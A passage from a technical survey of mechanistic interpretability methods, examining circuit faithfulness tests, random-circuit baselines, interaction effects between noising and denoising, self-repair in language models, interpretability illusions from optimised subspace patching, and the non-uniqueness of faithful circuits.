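Shi and colleagues turned three ideas about what a perfect circuit should do into statistical tests. Each test starts from the assumption that the circuit has the ideal property, and the circuit passes unless the data contradict that assumption. A circuit can therefore pass just because there are too few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

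The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to do better on a given prompt. With $\Delta$ as the circuit's task score minus the model's, a circuit passes if the results are compatible with

$$\big|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| < 0.1 .$$

The IOI circuit scored higher than the model on 24% of prompts, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and an induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed. The test depends only on which score is higher, so a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes.

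For the independence test, the researcher corrupts the circuit and scores the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, these scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores on the same prompts. Shi and colleagues measure the dependence and compare it with the values they get after shuffling the full model's scores between prompts. The IOI circuit failed ($p = 0.01$), but this may not mean that the remaining components carry information about the task. Some names get higher scores than others in almost any context, which could make the two sets of logit differences correlate.

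The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. For each edge $e$ in circuit $C$, Shi and colleagues calculate the average change in the score $s$ when they remove it:

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big| ,$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. To decide whether a change is large, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the effect. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. An edge counts as unnecessary if the test shows that its effect does not exceed at least 90% of these reference effects.

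The results for the six circuits they tested were:

| Test | Two compiled models | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main text reports a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges. The induction circuit's passes are not directly comparable with the other results because the circuit comes from a small two-layer model and Shi and colleagues tested it with zeros instead of resampled values.

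Failing the minimality test can mean that much of the circuit is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

### Random circuits as a comparison

Since no circuit from a trained model passed all three strict tests, Shi and colleagues also used an easier standard: whether a circuit is better than a random one. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size, then compared the published circuit with 100 of these. The published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show with 95% confidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits.

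The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit of that size still leaves out many important edges, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of being included, the chance that a random circuit would contain all 1,041 edges of the IOI circuit would be less than 1 in $10^{47}$. For the 24-edge version of the docstring circuit that Geng and colleagues use, the chance is about 8%. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

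Knocking out any of the four published circuits did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size taken from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study how four language models distinguish living things from objects. At the size where each discovered circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than a circuit of random edges. The random circuits therefore scored close to zero, so beating them shows only that the search did better than chance.

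Random circuits are harder to beat when a model has few components and many of them do similar things. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a model that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Its proposed circuit has six of the model's 16 attention heads and scores 0.953 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The 200 random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, and 8 of them scored at least as high as the circuit. There are 8,008 possible sets, so roughly 320 may score at least as high. The circuit is better than most alternatives, but its score alone is no reason to prefer it to those 320.

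Random circuits make a more informative comparison if they have the same structure as the proposed circuit. Zhang and colleagues compared the heads they added to the IOI circuit with random additions of the same structure. The selected heads reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, while the random additions reproduced 17.3% to 41.3%. This rules out the possibility that any similar group of heads would have worked as well.

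Researchers can also randomise the model instead of the circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does this for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews much more accurately than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights, so their accuracy was not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

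## Why a measured effect can misstate a component's role

The effect of replacing one head depends on what the rest of the model is computing, so a circuit that beats every random circuit can still misrepresent the roles of its heads. Name mover 9.9 is the clearest example in the IOI circuit. Restoring its clean output in a run on an ABC prompt raises the logit difference by 2.58, but replacing that output in a clean run lowers it by only 0.29. Both experiments exchange the same two outputs of 9.9, so the difference in effect must come from the other components.

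### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues express this gap as a separate term. Let $Y(s, t)$ be the score, such as the logit difference, when the model runs on input $s$ and the component under test gives the output it had on input $t$. With $x$ as the clean input and $\tilde{x}$ as the corrupted one,

$$\underbrace{Y(x,x)-Y(x,\tilde{x})}_{\text{noising effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{Y(\tilde{x},x)-Y(\tilde{x},\tilde{x})}_{\text{denoising effect}} \;+\; \text{INT},$$

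$$\text{INT} = Y(x,x)-Y(\tilde{x},x)-Y(x,\tilde{x})+Y(\tilde{x},\tilde{x}).$$

The equation is true by definition, since the extra terms cancel. It is useful because a researcher can calculate the interaction from four runs, and its size shows how much the component's effect depends on its surroundings. For component A in the toy network, the four outputs are:

| | A gives its clean output (2) | A gives its corrupted output (0) | Effect of A |
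|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input (2) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Corrupted input (0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The interaction is 7 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 1, which is the difference between the noising effect of 4 and the denoising effect of 3. This difference arises because component B adds nothing until its total exceeds 1. In the corrupted run, half of A's contribution is needed to reach that threshold. In the clean run, the input alone exceeds it, so B responds to everything A adds. For B itself, the interaction is 7 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 0, because B's output goes only into the final sum.

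Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and treat the interaction as inflating or deflating the noising effect. This is partly a convention, because denoising measures A in a network where nothing else carries clean information, and that setting is no more natural than the clean run. Of the total rise from 0 to 7, A alone accounts for 3, the input without A accounts for 3, and the last 1 appears only when both are clean, so no fact determines which of them it should be attributed to.

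### Why interactions are normal in transformers

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier contributions around it to later layers. A head's bypass also includes the other heads in its layer. Noising changes the component's output but leaves the bypass clean. The residual stream adds the two together, and later components process the sum through layer normalisation, attention weights and nonlinear neurons, so their response to one contribution usually depends on the other.

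Suppose that switching from the corrupted to the clean input changes the component's output by $\delta_M$ and the bypass by $\delta_B$. If the score is a smooth function of the stream at that point, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B ,$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that function, averaged over the region between the four states. The interaction is therefore zero if the component gives the same output on both prompts, if the bypass is the same on both, or if the later layers respond to the two changes by simply adding their effects. These three conditions also hold for functions with sharp corners, like B's.

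The toy network meets the last condition, with no change to its components, when the clean input is 4 and the corrupted input is 2. B's total then stays above its threshold in all four runs. The two ordinary runs output 15 and 7, and both mixed runs output 11, so the effect of A is 4 in either direction and the interaction is 0. The interaction therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the component.

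This matches what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising and compared the rankings:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, swapped names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
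| IOI, ABC names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The agreement prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, so $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are both small. When the researchers moved the outputs of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Prompts with swapped names make the interaction small, but they also hide the induction heads, so a high correlation doesn't make an experiment better. Noising with swapped names would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with ABC names. A name still repeats in the swapped prompt, so the heads that detect repetition probably contribute less to the difference between the two runs.

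Interactions are also rare in the compiled transformers that researchers use to check their search methods. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found no measurable interaction in 99 of them. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. A method may therefore recover a compiled circuit perfectly without having been tested on interactions.

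### What the interaction reveals in the IOI circuit

Within most of the head groups that Wang and colleagues identified, the interactions have the same sign. These are the values with ABC prompts:

| Group | Interaction, lowest to highest head |
|---|---|
| Name movers | −2.28 to −0.44 |
| Backup name movers | −0.37 to +0.18 |
| Negative name movers | +0.02 to +0.37 |
| Previous token | +0.07 to +0.45 |
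| Duplicate token | +0.18 to +0.54 |
| Induction | +0.11 to +1.06 |
| S-inhibition | +0.38 to +1.24 |

A negative interaction means the head matters less when the rest of the model has clean information. For head 9.9, the interaction of −2.28 cancels most of the denoising effect. A positive interaction means the head needs other clean components, as the S-inhibition heads need name movers that can find "Mary" in the prompt.

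Noising and denoising rankings miss different groups of heads, so removing the interaction from the measurement changes which heads are missed. Wang and colleagues described four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) as behaving like name movers. Denoising ranks these four between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads, while noising ranks them between 15th and 128th. Noising ranks all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high (5.5, at 19th).

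These values are also averages, and for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect. GPT-2 small happens to divide this task among fairly distinct groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that where a function is instead spread over many components, one component's interaction mixes several relationships and may have no clear meaning.

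### Replacing several components together

Interactions also occur between the replaced components. For two components or groups $P$ and $Q$,

$$\text{effect}(P \text{ and } Q) = \text{effect}(P) + \text{effect}(Q) + \text{cross}(P,Q),$$

with all effects measured by noising. In the toy network, replacing A costs 4, replacing B costs 3 and replacing both costs 5, so the cross term is −2. With more components, there is a further term for every group of three, every group of four and so on. Scores for single heads therefore can't predict what happens when a researcher ablates a whole circuit.

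Across 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts, the cross term is large enough that ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by less (3.68) than ablating only the circuit's 26 heads (4.75). This holds for 860 of the individual pairs. Ablating only the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so the cross term is 3.68 − (4.75 + 1.44), or about −2.5. These 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but once the circuit has been ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1. Their clean outputs must by then be shifting the logits toward the wrong name.

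If these prompts start near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating every head leaves a logit difference of about zero, roughly as expected when all the heads give their outputs for a sentence that contains neither name. Ablating only the circuit leaves a difference of about −1.2, a clear preference for "John". So part of the 4.75 is damage from combining two sentences in one run, rather than the circuit's contribution. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replaced edges.

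The cross terms between smaller groups are easier to interpret. They are negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head, and the lowest is −0.50, for heads 8.6 and 5.5. Each head in such a pair matters less once the other is ablated, as one would expect if the later head passes on what the earlier one supplies.

A positive cross term means that each part matters more when the other is ablated, which suggests overlapping functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an example in the greater-than circuit by replacing MLP outputs with averages. Ablating the MLP block in layer 1 lowered their score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. When they used resampled values instead of averages, the excess was 0.194. Hanna and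 colleagues had described these early blocks as a chain without testing them in combination.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found were the first known case of a more general compensation effect. McGrath and colleagues later saw similar compensation on factual prompts when they removed entire layers. Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested whether compensation also occurs on ordinary text when only one head is removed.

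They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. If nothing compensates for the head, replacing it should lower the logit by about that amount. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change and the expected one:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

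For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda applied this method to GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, using up to a million tokens per model. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. To measure each head while it performed its own function, they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. In the early layers, removing a head often did more damage than its direct effect implied, because later components relied on its output.

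Later components usually compensated only partly for an ablated head, and the amount varied so much between tokens that no simple correction is possible. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the result of ablation. Sometimes ablating a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit. A rule such as "later components restore 70% of what is lost" fails on individual prompts, even if it describes the average for one dataset.

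#### Compensation by layer normalisation

Part of the self-repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the correct answer tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The new scale $S'$ is smaller, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains:

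$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, resampling reduces that effect to zero, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the head's 0.5 effect, even though no other component's output changed.

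For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resampled values, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. Zeros also changed the scale most. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100% to get that estimate, and they present it as a rough indication. (Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

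#### Compensation by neurons

Other cases come from neurons that normally cancel part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Resampling the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons of this kind often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP blocks have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron in the final block made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

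It is debatable whether ablation gives a wrong answer here. Ablation measures the 0.3 that the head and the neuron together add to the logit, while the direct effect of 1 describes only what the head writes. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a fully compensated head is irrelevant, or important but replaceable. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. The ablation result is the right number for predicting how the model behaves without the head, but it can greatly understate the head's role in how the intact model gets its answer.

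Rushing and Nanda also speculate that self-repair doesn't need dedicated backup heads, because each layer may correct errors that remain in the stream's estimate of the final answer. If one head fails to copy a name, the signal that a name needs copying is still in the stream, and a later head with the same ability can respond to it.

### Exposing backups by joint ablation

A researcher can reveal a backup by measuring its effect after removing the main component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this by removing all three name movers together. Heads 10.2 and 10.6 then had a larger effect than in the intact model. Ablating head 11.2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowers it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone.

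Among the heads they report, 10.7, a negative name mover, changed the most. Its effect went from −1.25 in the intact model to +0.27 without the name movers. This head normally lowers the score of whichever name the model is about to output, so when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", it stops suppressing that name. The cross term is the same whichever part the researcher removes first, so removing the name movers would look about 1.5 more damaging in a model that had already lost 10.7. Much of the resilience that Wang and colleagues saw may come from this loss of suppression, and only part of it from heads that start copying names.

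Joint ablation can also show that an apparent backup is not one. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have negative interactions, as redundant heads should, but ablating the name movers hardly increases these heads' importance. Whatever reduces their importance in a clean run must therefore involve other parts of the model.

Rushing and Nanda suggest keeping the model closer to its normal states during an ablation by not replacing activations with zeros, or by holding the normalisation scale at its clean value. Holding the scale fixed also removes the compensation that comes from it. They also suggest using path patching instead of replacing whole components. Even without joint ablation, a large direct effect and a small total effect for the same head suggest compensation.

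Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about the consequences for circuit analysis. A circuit only has to include the important components, and a few components usually matter so much more than the others that even a large underestimate won't exclude them. This is plausible for ordinary text, where they showed that compensation is incomplete. The IOI results are more worrying, since noising makes name mover 9.6 look harmful. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that compensation may be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts, and most circuit research uses such prompts.

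### Combinations of activations that no input produces

Resampling uses only outputs that the component produces on some input, but those outputs may never occur alongside the other activations in the run. In the toy network, A always adds the stream's starting value to the stream. Noising A combines a starting value of 2 with a contribution of 0, which happens on no input. The mismatch makes no difference here, because B receives only the total of 2, which it also receives on an ordinary input of 1.

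*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric argument to show how commonly combining parts of natural states produces an unnatural one. Suppose a model's natural states for one type of input fill a disc of radius $r$, with coordinates measured from its centre. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, both on the disc's edge, gives $(r, r)$. This point is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge. Only a box aligned with the coordinate axes contains every such mixture of its own points. The proof concerns coordinates of a single vector, but the same reasoning applies to the outputs of several heads, since these are usually correlated.

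Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, as B does in the toy network. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and affects the output only because of the intervention.

They illustrate this with a small network that recognises inputs of type A. Three units read a state of four numbers, and a positive sum of their outputs means "type A":

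- Unit 1 gives $\max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$.
- Unit 2 gives $\max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$.
- Unit 3 gives $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$.

The natural states of type A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural states of type B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive on all four. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 give 0, but unit 3 gives 0.5, so the network outputs "type A". The intervention has produced the predicted output through a unit that plays no part in recognising A.

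A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a strong enough signal from a separate context input makes the network answer "type C". A signal of 0.8 is too weak to do this on any natural state. After the intervention, unit 3 already contributes half of what is required for C, so the same signal changes the answer to C.

To see how often interventions leave the natural range, Grant and colleagues measured three methods: adding an average difference, as above; replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into separate features; and exchanging directions found by optimisation. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural samples differ from each other. Grant and colleagues did not test replacing whole heads or MLP blocks. They note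 that such a difference does not by itself invalidate a result, and that the same difference can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another.

The evidence suggests that replacing a whole component can distort how much a behaviour changes, but it doesn't show the replacement producing the predicted answer through a route the model never uses. The change in normalisation scale is one such distortion, and the extra damage from ablating only the IOI circuit is probably another. Li and Janson's comparison with optimal constants also suggests distortion, since most of the damage from random draws came from the replacement value itself.

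### Directions chosen by optimisation

That stronger failure is better documented for interventions on part of a component's output. A component can carry several kinds of information in different directions of the same vector, so researchers sometimes exchange only one direction between two runs. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the component's activations on two inputs, the patched activation is

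$$a_2 + (v^\top a_1 - v^\top a_2)\,v .$$

A common way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction whose exchange best produces the output a hypothesis predicts.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a measured effect can mislead. In its smallest example, a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first number has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is 0 on every input. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 2 and patches in information from a run on 5, using the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The hidden state changes from (2, 0, 2) to (3.5, 1.5, 2), and the output becomes 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5, the same as in the run on 5.

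The patch has worked perfectly, even though the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 2. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first number and transferred half of it to the second, which is connected to the output. Patching either the first or the second number alone would have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that tells the name movers which of the opening names to avoid. The S-inhibition heads send this signal at the last token. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between them and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The researchers exchanged activations between sentences with the opening names in opposite orders, trying to make the model prefer the repeated name:

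| What they exchanged | Logit difference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Entire hidden layer of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that layer found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the stream found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

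A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. Exchanging only the direction in the MLP block removes almost half of the logit difference, even though exchanging the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot reach the block's output. Such a part can exist because the block reduces 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer have no effect on its output. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect under the same check.

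The whole-layer exchange avoids this error because it gives every direction the value it had in one natural run, so the dormant direction stays dormant. Makelov and colleagues also ruled out simple overfitting by testing on new names, objects, places and templates. When they replaced the block's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect, which suggests that such a search can succeed regardless of what the block has learned. They also found similar directions for recalling facts in GPT-2 XL.

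In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition includes intuitive and desirable explanations. The proposed test can therefore, they argue, reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

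The three-number network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing its hidden layer in rotated coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one, so the labels there are arbitrary. They argue that a similar rotation in the IOI case would mix activations from separate components. It is also possible that the MLP block really carries the signal twice, in two directions that cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because they expect almost every MLP block between two communicating components to contain such a pair.

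Whichever side is right about the definition, the first two rows of the table support different conclusions about the block's role. A researcher who claims that the block normally passes on the position of the names would have to explain why exchanging everything in it has no effect.

### Planting hidden pathways to measure the risk

Neither side could check its view directly, because nobody knows which pathways GPT-2 uses naturally. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore built hidden pathways of their own into four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on all the test prompts, so the model behaves as before. They can activate when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. Switching them off then shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

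When these pathways were available, optimisation usually found them. On a pronoun task (choosing "he" or "she"), DAS relied mainly on planted pathways for 81% to 100% of its successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway. These figures exclude pathways that kept every neuron within its natural range, which DAS used much less. On subject-verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, DAS made little use of the planted pathways in GPT-2 but used them more in the larger models. In GPT-2, a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun-task successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

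A replaced activation can look normal and still give a misleading result. Liu and Chen measured how far each altered activation lay from its nearest natural neighbour and tested whether this distance could identify the successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, the distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Drawing resampled values from real inputs is therefore only limited reassurance, because the result depends on how the later layers respond to them.

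In their own test, Liu and Chen repeat the intervention while restricting each neuron in those later layers to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer. If the preference for that answer falls by more than its typical size in a natural run, they conclude that the intervention relied on unusual activity.

In the unmodified models, almost no successful interventions failed this test. At most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied on unusual activity in any combination of model and task. When the whole residual stream at one position was replaced, the figure was 0.0% for every model and task. A harder version of the test barred DAS from using both the direction it had originally found and the direction along which natural activations vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes failed the test.

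Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on subject-verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns relied on neurons outside their natural range. All of these cases involved the last token, where replacing the whole stream never caused this reliance. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to confirm them, and because restricting neurons may itself trigger compensation in later layers and exaggerate the dependence.

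In models with planted pathways, the test also detected at most 2.6% of the misleading successes in which each neuron stayed within its natural range and only the combination was unusual. It detected 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their natural range.

This limits what we can conclude about resample ablation from the 0.0%. Replacing the whole stream at one position inserts a vector that the model produced in a single run. Testing a circuit instead adds head outputs from two runs, and their combination may be abnormal even if each output is normal. Liu and Chen did not test such combinations, and their method might miss the effects.

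Resample ablation has one protection that DAS lacks, because its replacement values come from a chosen prompt and aren't adjusted to produce the right answer. But an automatic search chooses which of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small receive those values, and it keeps the combinations that best match the model's output. Such a search could in principle settle on a combination that works through a hidden pathway, and none of these studies tested for that.

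## What a faithful circuit shows about the model's mechanism

Even without hidden pathways, a high faithfulness score supports only a narrow claim. Suppose a circuit for IOI recovers 95% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when every other edge carries its value from an ABC prompt. This result supports the claim that, on average over these prompts, the sentence-specific information in the circuit's edges is enough to bring the logit difference to within 5% of the full model's, while the other edges still supply what the clean and corrupted sentences have in common.

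A circuit's faithfulness score can change with different corrupted prompts, a different metric or a different rule for which edges to keep. An average score of 95% can also include prompts on which the circuit fails completely.

A faithfulness score doesn't establish that the circuit is the only one that works, that it is specific to the task, or that each part has the function researchers assign to it, though researchers usually hope to learn all three.

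### How many circuits can be faithful

In the toy network, the clean input is 2, the corrupted input is 0 and the full output is 7. Suppose that any positive output counts as the right answer. Each of these small circuits then has perfect accuracy:

| Edges kept | Output |
|---|---|
| Input to output | 2 |
| Input to A, A to output | 2 |
| Input to B, B to output | 1 |
| Input to A, A to B, B to output | 1 |

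The first three have no edge in common. Of the 64 subsets of the six edges, 47 give a positive output, but only the complete network outputs 7. The number of faithful circuits therefore depends heavily on how strict the score is.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted circuits in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit on its own, with all other neurons and connections deleted, and found 85 that classified the validation data perfectly.

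Each of these circuits also had many possible interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on the inputs (0, 0), 0.4 on (0, 1), 0.5 on (1, 0) and 1.1 on (1, 1). A researcher who counts everything above 0.2 as "on" will conclude that the neuron computes OR. With a cutoff of 0.8 it computes AND, and with a cutoff of 0.45 it copies the first input. Méloux and colleagues searched for every combination of these readings that is consistent from layer to layer and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

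The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search skipped circuits that kept nearly the whole network. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

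These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Some of the 85 circuits must be nested, since the full network is a perfect circuit and contains all the others. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves little evidence for telling circuits apart, and accuracy is a lenient measure, as the toy network shows. Deleting the rest of the network is also closer to zero ablation than to resampling. The result proves that passing a faithfulness test doesn't make a circuit unique, but we can't infer from it how many different circuits would pass a strict resampling test in GPT-2.

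Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting quantities. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may also be satisfied with any explanation that works. But two faithful circuits can make different predictions about an intervention. In the toy network, the circuit that runs straight from input to output implies that removing A is harmless, while the circuit through A implies that removing it makes the answer wrong. Removing A from the full network lowers the output from 7 to 3, which still gives the right answer. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't resolve the problem, because one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation.

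### Different circuits for the same copying task

Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in trained language models under resample ablation. They compared the 75 circuits from their copying task to see whether the circuits for rare words differed from those for common words. A difference could mean that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The circuits did differ. The first two columns of numbers below give the average Jaccard index between circuits from the same set of words and from different sets:

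| Model | Overlap, same words | Overlap, different words | Accuracy gain on own words | Accuracy gain on other words | Gain from random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.027 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.010 |

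Circuits for different words consistently overlapped less than circuits for the same word, but the gap was small in absolute terms and was 0.51 to 1.56 times the standard deviation across repeated searches. In the four larger models, rarer words had larger circuits.

The last three columns show whether these structural differences matter. Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges shared by the circuits for all five sets of words, added the edges that ACDC had found for only one set, and measured how much accuracy rose on that set and on the others. Edges that looked specialised for rare words were almost as useful for common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own words and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. The figure was lowest in Pythia-70M, at 81%.

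Most of these apparently specialised edges also depended on chance, as between 87% and 93% appeared in only one of the three searches on their own set of words. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches on the same words, yet each circuit worked about as well on the test prompts from another search as on its own. Keeping the edges shared by at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits in every model above 70 million parameters.

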